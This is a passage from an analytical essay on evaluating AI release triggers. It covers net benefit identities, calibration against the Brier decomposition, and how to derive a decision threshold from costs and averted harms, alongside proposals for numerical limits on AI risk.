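| Average forecast for the ten restricted models | Enrichment term | Calibration term | Net benefit |
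|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| 0.30 | 0.031 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 0.50 | 0.094 | −0.063 | 0.031 |
| 0.90 | 0.219 | −0.188 | 0.031 |

Raising the average from 0.5 to 0.9 more than doubles the enrichment term, and the calibration term falls by as much as the enrichment term rises. The developer makes the same forty decisions in every row.

A developer that published only the enrichment term could make its trigger look several times better by asking for bolder forecasts. It would also never have a bad result to report. Every restricted model has a forecast of at least t, so f is at least t and the enrichment term can't be negative. Even random forecasts would have a positive enrichment term if some were above the threshold.

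The calibration term is also easy to misread. It is positive in the row for 0.20, and Hoessly calls a positive value a bonus, but those experts were miscalibrated too. They gave a 20% chance of being dangerous to a group of models, 30% of which were. A positive term means that the trigger did better than its forecasts implied, even if they implied very little benefit.

Net benefit uses only one threshold, so it doesn't penalize an exaggerated forecast that stays on the same side of that threshold. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) discusses a family of scores that each penalize false alarms and misses at a single threshold. These scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters can't expect to score better by stating a probability they don't believe, but they aren't "strictly proper", because some dishonest forecasts do equally well. At a threshold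 of 0.2, for example, an expert who believes 0.3 and says 0.9 gets the same score as if they had said 0.3. Net benefit has the same weakness, so a developer that wants honest probabilities as well as correct decisions has to reward its experts using a different score.

### Dangers among the released models

Both terms describe only the models that the developer restricted. Suppose that 12 of the 30 released models had been dangerous instead of 3. The enrichment term, the calibration term and net benefit would all stay the same, and 0.031 would still look like a modest success. But 15 of the 40 models would now be dangerous, so restrict-all would have a net benefit of 0.219, far higher than the trigger's.

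A companion identity measures this. Let m be the event rate among the released models, which is 3/30 or 0.10 in the original record. If the developer had restricted these models as well, it would have added a share (1−s) × m of justified restrictions and a share (1−s) × (1−m) of needless ones. The trigger's advantage over restrict-all is the harm it avoided by not imposing the needless restrictions, minus the good it gave up by not imposing the justified ones:

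Net benefit − restrict-all = (1−s) × (1−m) × t/(1−t) − (1−s) × m

Putting this over 1−t makes the numerator (1−s) × [t × (1−m) − m × (1−t)]. The tm terms cancel, leaving:

Net benefit − restrict-all = (1−s)/(1−t) × (t − m)

A trigger therefore beats restrict-all exactly when the event rate among the models it lets through is below t. In the record, the advantage is 0.75/0.8 × (0.20 − 0.10), or 0.9375 × 0.10, which is 0.094. Counting directly gives the same answer. Restrict-all would have produced 6 justified restrictions and 34 needless ones, for a net benefit of −0.063, and 0.031 is 0.094 higher than that. (The enrichment term is also 0.094, but this is a coincidence.)

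This advantage also splits into a claim and a correction. The average forecast for the thirty released models is 0.05, because ten average 0.11 and twenty average 0.02. Adding and subtracting it gives:

Claimed advantage = 0.9375 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.141

Correction = 0.9375 × (0.05 − 0.10) = −0.047

Actual advantage = 0.141 − 0.047 = 0.094

The forecasts implied that one or two of the released models would be dangerous, but three were. Errors do the most harm when forecasts below the threshold are too low or forecasts above it are too high. These experts made both errors, so they overstated the trigger's advantage over both restrict-none and restrict-all.

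A simpler calibration check that compared only the totals would have missed both mistakes. Over the whole record, the forecasts add up to 6.5 dangerous models, and there were 6, so the experts would have seemed well calibrated. The totals are close because the experts overestimated the number of dangerous models above the threshold by 2 and underestimated the number below it by 1.5.

Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, proposed a separate net benefit for untreated patients, which swaps the roles of the sick and the healthy. For a release trigger, it is the share of all models that are safe and left unrestricted, minus (1−t)/t times the share that are dangerous and missed. In the record this is 27/40 − 4 × (3/40), or 0.375. The unit is now one safe model left unrestricted, which at this threshold is worth a quarter of a justified restriction, so multiplying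 by a quarter gives 0.094, the same advantage over restrict-all as before.

Rousson and Zumbrunn also add the two net benefits to get an "overall" net benefit. Adding them never changes which of two triggers is better at a given threshold, but the two quantities are in different units. The companion identity avoids this problem by expressing every term in units of justified restrictions.

A perfect trigger would restrict every dangerous model and no others. Its net benefit would equal the share of models that are dangerous, here 6/40 or 0.15. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) writes net benefit as this maximum minus a loss from both kinds of error. In the record the loss is 0.119, of which 0.075 comes from the three missed dangers and 0.044 from the seven needless restrictions.

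Averages can also hide differences between kinds of cases. Hoessly imagines 50 men and 50 women, with a treatment threshold of 0.5. Ten men and forty women receive a forecast of 0.8, everyone else receives 0.2, and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated for the group as a whole. But the ten men with high forecasts have a true risk of only 0.4, so treating them is worse than treating no men. The ten women with low forecasts have a true risk of 0.6, so leaving them untreated is worse than treating all women. A record that combined forecasts about biology and cybersecurity could have the same problem. Calculating the identities separately for each domain would fix this, but would leave fewer cases in each.

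### What the identities assume

The two identities and their splits are exact for any set of outcomes because they are only arithmetic on the observed counts. They don't require the experts to be well calibrated or the cases to be independent. If all 40 models were close variants of a single system, or if the experts had all copied their forecasts from one colleague, the terms would still add up to net benefit. The only formal requirement is that the developer restricted some models and released others, because a group with no models has no event rate.

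They do take the recorded outcomes as given, so any mistakes in later testing carry over into every term.

The identities also describe only past releases. As Hoessly points out, the net benefit of a record is one of a range of results that chance could have produced. A trigger that beat restrict-none on past releases may not do so in expectation, and one that did worse may have done so only by chance. How well past releases predict future ones depends on how many there are and especially on how independent they are of one another.

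### Reliability and resolution

Meteorologists had been splitting forecast scores into parts for decades before Hoessly. In 1973 Allan Murphy divided the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, into three components. To calculate them, an analyst groups together all the cases that received the same forecast and finds the event rate in each group. With each group counting in proportion to its size:

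- Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's forecast and its event rate. Lower is better, despite the name.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between a group's event rate and the overall event rate. Higher is better, because it means the forecasts separate risky cases from safe ones.
- Uncertainty is the overall event rate times one minus that rate. It doesn't depend on the forecasts.

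The Brier score equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Suppose for simplicity that every forecast in the record equals its group's average, which is 0.50, 0.11 or 0.02. Then reliability is 0.0132, resolution is 0.0075 and uncertainty is 0.1275, so the Brier score is 0.1332.

Replacing each forecast with the event rate of its group changes 0.50 to 0.30, and both 0.11 and 0.02 to 0.10. The Brier score improves by 0.0132 to 0.1200, and this improvement is exactly the reliability component. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, proves that reliability always equals the score of the original forecasts minus the score of the recalibrated ones. Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, derive a general version in which miscalibration is the distance between a forecast and its recalibrated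 counterpart.

Reliability therefore isolates the loss that recalibration could recover, unlike Hoessly's calibration term. In the record the calibration term is −0.063, but recalibrating the experts' forecasts would not have raised net benefit. The recalibrated forecasts are 0.30 for the ten restricted models and 0.10 for the thirty released ones. All of them are on the same side of 0.2 as before, so the developer would make the same decisions and net benefit would still be 0.031. The calibration term is negative because the experts expected five dangerous models among the ten and there were only three, which correcting the forecasts doesn't change.

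Recalibration can improve the Brier score without improving any of a particular developer's decisions, because the score averages over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Changing forecasts of 0.50 to 0.30 helps a developer whose threshold is between those values, who would no longer restrict ten models of which only 30% are dangerous. Changing forecasts of 0.02 to 0.10 helps a developer whose threshold is between those values, such as 0.05. Neither change affects a developer whose threshold is 0.2.

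Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, give the recoverable loss at a single threshold. For a group of cases with the same forecast, it is zero if the forecast and the event rate are on the same side of the threshold. Otherwise it is proportional to the distance between the event rate and the threshold. In units of net benefit:

Recoverable loss = (the group's share of all cases)/(1−t) × |event rate − t|

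If only one of the ten restricted models had been dangerous, their event rate would have been 0.10, and recalibration would have moved their forecasts below the threshold. The developer would then have gained 0.3125 × 0.10, or 0.031, by releasing them, and this gain is the recoverable loss. The calibration term would have been −0.125, four times as large in magnitude.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two benefits of acting on perfectly calibrated forecasts. The decision maker has "no surprises", because their average loss is what the forecasts led them to expect, and "no regrets", because no correction of the forecasts would have led to better decisions. Hoessly's calibration term measures surprise, and Murphy's reliability measures regret. At a threshold of 0.2, the surprise in the record is large and the regret is zero.

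The calibration term can also be zero when recalibration would raise net benefit. Suppose the developer restricted five models with forecasts of 0.3, none of them dangerous, and five with forecasts of 0.7, all of them dangerous. The average forecast and the event rate are both 0.5, so the calibration term is zero and there is no surprise. But recalibration would lower the first five forecasts to zero, so the developer would release those models and net benefit would rise by 0.031. The calibration term doesn't reflect this because it compares averages for the whole restricted group, where forecasts that are too high can cancel forecasts that are too low.

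The two are still connected. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, define a "cutoff calibration error". For any range of forecasts, they multiply the gap between the average forecast and the event rate by the share of cases in that range. The error is the largest such product over all possible ranges. For the range from t upwards, the product is the size of Hoessly's calibration term before division by 1−t. In the record, this product is 0.05.

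Rossellini and colleagues prove that recalibration can reduce the expected loss from decisions by at most twice the cutoff error, if it keeps the forecasts in the same order. They think this condition is reasonable, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain was between 20% and 50%. A developer can therefore be confident that recalibration would help little if the error is small over every range, but when the error is large, recalibration may help a lot or not at all.

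A developer can also find the recoverable amount by trial. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, keep the weight of a false alarm fixed, try every cut-off on the forecasts and take the highest net benefit. They call the curve of these values the "upper envelope", and its distance above the ordinary decision curve is the net benefit that recalibration could add at each threshold. In the record, restricting only the ten highest forecasts gives a net benefit of 0.031, restricting the top twenty gives 0, and restricting all forty gives −0.063, so the developer was already using the best of these cut-offs.

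Real forecasts show the same difference between one threshold and all of them. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared forecasts of whether the sun would produce a flare of at least a certain strength the next day. Under the Brier score, Trinity College Dublin's forecasts were more than twice as miscalibrated as the Royal Observatory of Belgium's (0.034 against 0.014). But at a threshold of one half, recalibration would have corrected about as many wrong calls for Dublin (4.2 per hundred forecasts) as for Belgium (3.8).

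Whether the developer should keep consulting the experts can depend on which measure it uses. Giving all forty models the overall event rate of 0.15 would produce a Brier score of 0.1275, which is better than the experts' 0.1332, so by that measure the developer should stop asking them. But a forecast of 0.15 would never trigger a restriction at a threshold of 0.2, so its net benefit would be zero, compared with 0.031 for the experts. The experts made large errors, but mostly at probabilities that don't matter to this developer.

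Unlike Hoessly's method, Murphy's needs several cases with the same forecast, and experts who give careful probabilities may never repeat one. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) explains that when every forecast is different, each group contains one case and has an event rate of 0 or 1, so "recalibration" replaces every forecast with the outcome. Reliability then equals the whole Brier score, which means all the error counts as miscalibration even though removing it would have required knowing the outcomes in advance.

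Analysts usually avoid this by combining similar forecasts into bins, but the results depend on the bins they choose. Dimitriadis and colleagues use an algorithm that chooses the bins automatically by finding the best-fitting event rates that never fall as the forecasts rise. Hoessly's split divides the forecasts only once, at t, and the developer has already made that division.

Even with sensible bins, the estimated recoverable loss is likely to be too high, because the analyst corrects the forecasts and scores them using the same outcomes. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that this makes the score achievable through recalibration look better than it is.

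Recalibration also can't separate models that received the same forecast. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the resulting error "grouping loss", since it comes from treating cases with different true probabilities alike. In the record, the trigger's net benefit is 0.119 below that of a perfect trigger, and recalibrating the three groups would not reduce that gap at this threshold. The developer would need better evidence about the models, enough to distinguish the three dangerous models it restricted from the seven safe ones, and to identify the three dangerous models it released.

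## Setting the threshold when its value is disputed

The trigger in the worked record has a positive net benefit at a threshold of 0.2. The developer must still justify choosing 0.2, based on the losses a restriction causes and the harm it prevents.

Suppose a restriction costs C whether or not the model is dangerous. This cost includes the developer's lost revenue and whatever users lose by waiting or by getting a weaker product. If the model is dangerous, the restriction also averts expected harm B. If the model is safe, it averts nothing. When the probability of danger is p:

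Expected gain from restricting = pB − C

The gain is zero when p equals C/B, so this is the decision threshold:

t = C/B

If C is $100 million and B is $500 million, t is 0.2. If B is $2 billion, t is 0.05.

The weight in the net benefit formula also comes from B and C. A justified restriction gains B − C and a needless one loses C, so the ratio of loss to gain is C/(B − C), which equals t/(1−t). With B at $500 million, the gain is $400 million and the loss is $100 million, the same four-to-one ratio as before. One unit of net benefit is therefore worth $400 million, and the trigger's net benefit of 0.031 is worth $12.5 million per model. The total over the 40 models is $500 million, which is three gains of $400 million minus seven losses of $100 million.

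This assumes that a needless restriction costs as much as a justified one. Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2024), in *The continuous net benefit*, give a more general formula with a separate value for each of the four boxes:

(1−t)/t = (value of a justified restriction − value of a missed danger) / (value of releasing a safe model − value of a needless restriction)

In the example, the right-hand side is 400/100, so t is again 0.2. If quick follow-up tests let the developer lift needless restrictions early, so that each costs only $40 million, the right-hand side becomes 400/40 and t falls to about 0.09. A developer that can lift needless restrictions early should therefore restrict on weaker evidence.

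Only the ratio of B to C matters, as *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) notes for decision curves. So a developer that can't put a dollar figure on B may still be able to judge whether it is five or twenty times C.

### Why the threshold changes from one release to the next

C/B depends on the restriction, the safeguards already in place and what other companies sell, but a developer that uses one threshold for every model assumes it never changes. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $2.5 billion of expected harm if the developer released it without filters, and that strong filters would prevent 80% of whatever harm remained. The table shows how the threshold changes with the circumstances.

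| Decision | Extra cost | Extra harm averted if the model is dangerous | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add filters to a model with no other safeguards | $100 million | $2 billion | 0.05 |
| Add filters when existing safeguards already prevent three quarters of the harm | $100 million | $500 million | 0.20 |
| Add filters when 80% of the harm would happen anyway through a rival's model | $100 million | $400 million | 0.25 |
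| Withhold the model instead of releasing it with filters | $200 million | $500 million | 0.40 |

The last row compares withholding the model with the next mildest option, adding filters. Filters cost $100 million and would avert $2 billion of harm, while withholding costs $300 million in total and would avert all $2.5 billion. Withholding therefore costs an extra $200 million to avert an extra $500 million of harm, which gives a threshold of 0.40. Compared with an unfiltered release, its threshold would be 0.12. The developer should add filters at a forecast of 0.05 or more and withhold the model only at 0.40 or more. If the extra cost of a restriction is greater than the extra harm it could avert, t is above 1 and no forecast can justify the restriction.

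The row about rivals is the most controversial. Comparing a model with those already on sale is reasonable for a single decision, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) warns that comparisons with earlier AI systems can gradually normalise intolerable risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models. Each new model may then add little risk relative to its chosen baseline while total risk keeps rising.

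In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) also warn that if companies take into account the models they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Suppose two companies have equally capable models. If only one restricts its release, it averts $400 million of harm at a cost of $100 million, so its threshold is 0.25. If both restrict, they avert $2 billion of harm at a total cost of $200 million, so their joint threshold is 0.10. At a forecast of 0.15, a company that expects the other to release does better to release too, even though the result would be better if both restricted. A regulator that can bind both companies should therefore use a lower threshold than either would use alone.

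### The same forecasts at a threshold of 0.05

In the worked record, lowering t from 0.2 to 0.05 brings the ten models with middling forecasts into the restricted group. The developer now restricts twenty models, of which four are dangerous:

Net benefit = 4/40 − (16/40) × 0.05/0.95 = 0.100 − 0.021 = 0.079

This is higher than the 0.031 at a threshold of 0.2, but the two scores are in different units, since a justified restriction is now worth $1.9 billion. The useful comparison is with restrict-all at the same threshold:

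Restrict-all = 6/40 − (34/40) × 0.05/0.95 = 0.150 − 0.045 = 0.105

The trigger is now worse than restricting every model regardless of its forecast. Two of the twenty models released under it are dangerous, a rate of 10%, which is twice the threshold. Restricting those twenty as well would cost $2 billion and avert $4 billion of harm.

Hoessly's split doesn't reveal this problem. The twenty restricted models have an average forecast of 0.305 and an event rate of 0.20, and s/(1−t) is 0.5/0.95, or 0.526:

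Enrichment term = 0.526 × (0.305 − 0.05) = 0.134

Calibration term = 0.526 × (0.20 − 0.305) = −0.055

A developer that looked only at the negative calibration term would conclude that its experts were too pessimistic. Asking them to be more optimistic would make matters worse, because the harmful error was too much optimism. They gave an average forecast of 0.02 to a group in which 10% of the models were dangerous, which now puts twenty models on the wrong side of the threshold. The companion split for released models does show this problem, since the forecasts implied an advantage of 0.016 over restrict-all and the actual difference was −0.026.

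Hoessly also compares two models in terms of calibration. The model with the higher net benefit is the one whose selected cases have an average outcome further above the threshold, after accounting for the number of cases selected. This comparison depends on the threshold, so the better set of experts for a developer with a threshold of 0.2 can be the worse set for a developer with a threshold of 0.05.

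### When the stakes are uncertain

Suppose the developer knows that C is $100 million but thinks B is equally likely to be $500 million or $2 billion. The two possibilities imply thresholds of 0.2 and 0.05, so it might seem natural to use their average, 0.125. This is a mistake. The developer wants the highest expected gain, so it should average the stakes before dividing:

t = expected C / expected B = $100 million / $1.25 billion = 0.08

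At a forecast of 0.10, for example, restricting the model loses $50 million if B is $500 million and gains $100 million if B is $2 billion. The average result is a gain of $25 million, so the developer should restrict the model, but using the averaged threshold would lead it to release the model. When only B is uncertain, the averaged threshold is always too high, because averaging gives low values of B as much influence as high ones. When only C is uncertain, the two methods agree.

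Averaging net benefit across the two thresholds causes the same problem. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues imagine two equal-sized groups of patients with thresholds of 10% and 11%. Diagnosis hardly matters to the first group but is a matter of life or death for the second, so a simple average of the two net benefits would be misleading. In the worked record, a simple average leads to the wrong policy. The table compares restricting all forty models with restricting only the ten that have the highest forecasts.

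| | B = $500 million | B = $2 billion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net benefit of restricting the top ten | 0.031 | 0.066 | 0.049 |
| Net benefit of restricting all forty | −0.063 | 0.105 | 0.021 |
| Gain from restricting the top ten | $0.5 billion | $5.0 billion | $2.75 billion |
| Gain from restricting all forty | −$1.0 billion | $8.0 billion | $3.5 billion |

Restricting the top ten has the higher average net benefit, but restricting all forty has the higher average gain in dollars. The ranking in dollars is the right one to use, because a unit of net benefit is worth $400 million in the first column and $1.9 billion in the second. Net benefit calculated once, at the threshold of 0.08, is 0.060 for the top ten and 0.076 for all forty, which matches the ranking in dollars.

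The figure of 0.08 depends on the stakes being independent of whether the model is dangerous, and they may not be. If dangerous capabilities are easier to build than experts thought, both this model and rival models are more likely to have them, so restricting this one would avert less harm.

Suppose there are two equally likely possibilities. In the first, the capability is easy to build, the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.18 and B is $500 million. In the second, the capability is hard to build, the chance is 0.02 and B is $2 billion. The overall forecast is 0.10, which is above the threshold of 0.08, but the expected harm averted is only $65 million (half of 0.18 × $500 million plus half of 0.02 × $2 billion). Restricting the model costs $100 million, so the developer should release it. The general rule is to average B over the cases in which the model is dangerous. That average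 is $65 million divided by 0.10, or $650 million, which gives a threshold of 0.15.

### When people disagree about values

More evidence can narrow the uncertainty about B, but some disputes about t turn on judgments that evidence alone can't settle. Koessler and colleagues list several, including how much to value a human life or future generations and how cautious to be when uncertainty is high. Some regulators are more averse to large accidents than the number of deaths alone would justify. The Dutch nuclear industry's limit for an accident that kills ten people is a yearly probability of one in 100,000. The limit falls with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident that kills 100 people must be a hundred times less likely. Someone who applied this principle to AI would count a tenfold increase in harm as a hundredfold increase in B, and t would fall by a factor of 100 instead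 of 10.

When people's values lead them to different thresholds, an analyst can keep the developer's restrictions fixed and find the range of thresholds over which the verdict on them stays the same. This is more informative than averaging the thresholds, which could produce a figure that none of those people accept. In the worked record, 30% of the top ten models were dangerous, so restricting them was better than restricting nothing for anyone with a threshold below 0.30. Of the other thirty, 10% were dangerous, so releasing them was better than restricting everything for anyone with a threshold above 0.10. Everyone with a threshold between 0.10 and 0.30 should therefore prefer what the developer did to restricting every model or none.

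The range is easier to discuss as a ratio of harms, and it includes everyone who thinks missing a danger is between 2.3 and 9 times as bad as restricting a safe model. Two critics with thresholds of 0.15 and 0.25 can judge this record without settling their disagreement, but they would need to settle it if their thresholds were 0.05 and 0.2, because the critic at 0.05 should have wanted every model restricted. Both ends of the range are event rates from small groups, so a few different outcomes would move them.

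In a decision curve, the restrictions change along with the threshold, so the curve shows whether a person with a given threshold t would do well to follow the forecasts. If the restrictions are kept fixed instead, the result shows whether that person should approve of what the developer did.

Some measures combine a range of thresholds into one score. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* proves that averaging net benefit over an interval of thresholds is equivalent, with suitable rescaling, to computing a Brier score or a logarithmic score on clipped forecasts. Clipping moves any forecast outside the interval to the nearest end of the interval. For thresholds from 0.05 to 0.2, a forecast of 0.5 would count as 0.2 and a forecast of 0.02 as 0.05.

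This avoids rewarding accuracy at probabilities that affect nobody's decision, but the two scores weight the thresholds in the interval differently. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues call a threshold's weight its "importance" and show that giving every threshold equal importance ranks models by their likelihood (how probable they made the observed outcomes), whereas the Brier score gives most importance to thresholds near one half. A developer that publishes only the average has therefore decided how much each side's values count, and readers may not notice.

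### When the stakes differ between restricted models

Net benefit uses the same t for every case, but a record may include a model that could help criminals write convincing scam emails and another that could help start an epidemic. Each should have its own threshold, C/B, and its own place in the total. Let y be 1 if a model proved dangerous and 0 if it did not. The actual gain from restricting it is then yB − C. Adding and subtracting pB, and summing over all the restricted models, gives:

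Total gain = sum of (pB − C) + sum of B(y − p)

The first sum is the benefit expected from the forecasts, and the second corrects it for what happened. If every model has the same B and C, dividing both sums by the number of models in the record and by B − C gives Hoessly's enrichment and calibration terms. For the ten models restricted at a threshold of 0.2, the first sum is $1.5 billion and the second is −$1 billion, which gives the $500 million calculated earlier.

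When the stakes vary, each calibration error matters in proportion to B. Suppose a developer restricts ten models, each with a forecast of 0.5, at a cost of $100 million per model. B is $300 million for six of them and $2 billion for the other four. The forecasts imply three dangerous models in the first group and two in the second, for a total net gain of $3.9 billion. The table shows three possible results.

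| Dangerous among the six low-stakes models | Dangerous among the four high-stakes models | Correction | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −$0.6 billion | $3.3 billion |
| 3 | 0 | −$4.0 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 5 | 0 | −$3.4 billion | $0.5 billion |

In each of the first two rows, three of the ten models are dangerous, so a score that only counted cases would be the same for both, even though the restrictions were very worthwhile in one and cost more than they saved in the other. In the last row, exactly half the models are dangerous, as the experts forecast, so the ordinary calibration term would be zero. The weighted correction is still −$3.4 billion because the experts were wrong where the stakes were highest.

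By a similar calculation, the gain from releasing the models that the developer released, rather than restricting them too, is the sum of (C − yB), which equals the sum of (C − pB) plus the sum of B(p − y). If C is $100 million and B is $2 billion, releasing one dangerous model cancels the gain from nineteen safe releases.

The developer has to record B and C before anyone knows the outcome. If it could choose B afterwards, it could describe every danger it missed as small.

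### Proposals for numerical limits on AI risk

Older industries set numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should occur no more than once per billion flight hours, which *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) converts to one catastrophe per 114,155 plane-years. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. But industries don't agree on a figure that AI developers could copy. Koessler and colleagues report that the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

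These limits apply to the probability of harm, while t applies to the probability that a model has a dangerous capability. Converting a limit into a value of t requires q, the probability that a dangerous model would cause the harm if the developer didn't restrict it. If a safe model can't cause this harm, the probability of harm from an unrestricted model is p × q, which exceeds a limit L when p exceeds L/q.

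*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* offers two illustrative limits: a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, and a 1% chance per year of $500 million in economic damage. If q were 0.2, the first limit would imply a threshold of 0.5 and the second 0.05.

A fixed limit also implies a cost for the restriction, even if nobody states one. If the damage is exactly $500 million and the restriction would prevent all of it, B is 0.2 × $500 million, or $100 million. A threshold of 0.05 is then correct only if the restriction costs $5 million. If it costs $50 million, the limit is far stricter than this calculation supports. People who want a fixed limit may accept this, since many regulators refuse to weigh benefits once a risk is above the limit. Koessler and colleagues argue that benefits should still count when regulators choose the limit.

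AI developers rarely state the probability of harm at which they would act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades frameworks on whether they express the risk they will tolerate as a numerical probability multiplied by a numerical severity. It gave 0% to one that uses High and Critical capability thresholds, the levels in OpenAI's framework. Jackson, Raman and their co-authors at Berkeley found some numbers in developers' cybersecurity thresholds. Magic refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks, and xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In an early framework, OpenAI proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled productivity on key cyber tasks, but it later dropped this figure. All of these numbers help define the event or the severity of harm, but none is a probability at which the company would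 act.

The most detailed attempt is by Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. For each way of misusing a model, they multiply three quantities:

Expected harm per year = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

They then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI and add up the differences. They adjust the total by a factor that depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 for general public access and below 1 when the developer limits access. It can be above 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

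The cybersecurity estimate starts from about $500 billion of damage a year from cybercrime, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. How much AI adds to this damage is judged using a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten, while no model released before 2026 had completed it. The resulting estimate is that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year.

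Anterola and colleagues compare this with the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in damage. To keep the expected harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would create. The comparison is rough because California's figure applies to a single incident, while the estimate is a yearly total, mostly from small crimes such as phishing. The law defines how severe a catastrophe is but not how probable one must be before a developer should act to prevent it.

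The model estimates B but not C, so it can't produce a decision threshold without a further assumption. Suppose C, the cost to society of cutting exposure to 1.5%, were $1 billion a year, an invented figure. B would be about $66.9 billion and t about 0.015. Using the ends of the confidence interval for cybercrime damage would change t to about 0.075 or 0.0075. These thresholds may be too low. The estimate compares against a world without AI, which makes B too large if attackers could use a rival's model instead. It also leaves out AI's help to defenders. Offsetting all the harm from the least sophisticated attackers would still leave about $18 billion a year in harm, but most of the inputs are the authors' assumptions, including how much each form of access reduces exposure.

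The proposed minimum standard is based on test results rather than the dollar estimate. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model with a fixed computing budget completed the simulated attack often enough to statistically rule out a success rate of zero. This makes the standard easier to check, but the test measures capability, so a developer would still need a value of t to decide whether to restrict a model that had not yet taken the test or whose result was ambiguous.

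For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a number. Investigators can check estimates of cyber harm against breach reports and known vulnerabilities. But there have been effectively no attempts at sophisticated biological attacks, so nobody has observed the probability of success, and casualty figures are hypothetical. An attacker also has to succeed at several stages, and the tests mostly measure the early ones, which depend on information. If AI raised the chance of success at the planning stage from 0.3 to 0.9, but the chance of completing the remaining stages stayed at one in a thousand, the overall chance would rise only from 0.0003 to 0.0009. Laboratory automation could make the later stages easier too, and an attacker may have several ways to complete some of them.

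Anthropic has run trials that cover more of the process. Experts using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as those without it, and experts using Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. A later model seemed slightly less helpful, but the samples were small and the differences could be noise. No available test is at once difficult enough for current models, validated by several groups and relevant to the whole process. Anterola and colleagues therefore leave the threshold open and specify the evidence needed to set it, including expert estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest stages.

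A developer that has to decide now could still apply the rule for uncertain stakes, but the threshold would depend heavily on the largest estimate of B. If C is $100 million and B is equally likely to be $200 million or $20 billion, expected B is about $10 billion and t is about 0.01. Nearly all of that average comes from the $20 billion figure, so whoever supplies the worst case in effect chooses the threshold. When experts can't agree even on how likely each value of B is, the developer should publish the range of thresholds over which its decision holds, as it would for a dispute about values.

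Better modelling may narrow the range, but its methods are unsettled. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts have no consensus on what qualifies.

### Who should choose the threshold

A deeper objection to calculating t is that how much risk the public should bear is a political question, which a company can't settle by choosing values for C and B. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set limits and better incentives to set them well, because much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company.

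A developer that counts only its own losses can set a very different threshold from the one society would choose. Suppose a restriction costs the developer $100 million in revenue and costs users another $100 million in lost benefits. It would avert $2 billion of harm, of which the developer would have paid $250 million. The developer's threshold is then 100/250, or 0.4, while society's is 200/2,000, or 0.1.

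Ziosi and colleagues add that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high and many harms are hard to quantify. They mention an alternative, robust decision making, which tests each option against many plausible futures, but its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested.

A developer that declines to state a threshold still has one. If it restricts models with forecasts of 0.3 and releases models with forecasts of 0.1, its decisions make sense only if its threshold is between 0.1 and 0.3. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that companies implicitly decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they develop or release a model. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* also argues that developers reveal their risk tolerance through the safeguards they choose, but in a form that most outsiders can't interpret. Publishing the threshold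 gives regulators and the public a figure to challenge, though it doesn't make the threshold legitimate.

Some people reject the trade-off itself. Treaties against chemical and biological weapons treat certain risks as intolerable in principle, and some proposals would set similar red lines for AI. Taken literally, refusing to accept any chance of a dangerous capability means setting the threshold at zero. Needless restrictions then have no weight, and no trigger can do better than restricting every model. Anyone who wants a red line but would still allow some releases has to say how probable a crossing must be before the developer restricts a release, and that probability is their threshold, t.

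Once a regulator imposes a threshold, a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to produce a forecast just below it. Koessler and colleagues raise this problem for risk estimates in general and suggest outside assessors as one remedy. A public record of forecasts and outcomes could also help. If the threshold is 0.05 and a developer keeps releasing models with forecasts of 0.04, but 10% of those models turn out to be dangerous, the regulator can see from the record that restricting all of them would have been better. The regulator would need many resolved forecasts to tell this pattern from bad luck.

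## How well experts have forecast AI capabilities

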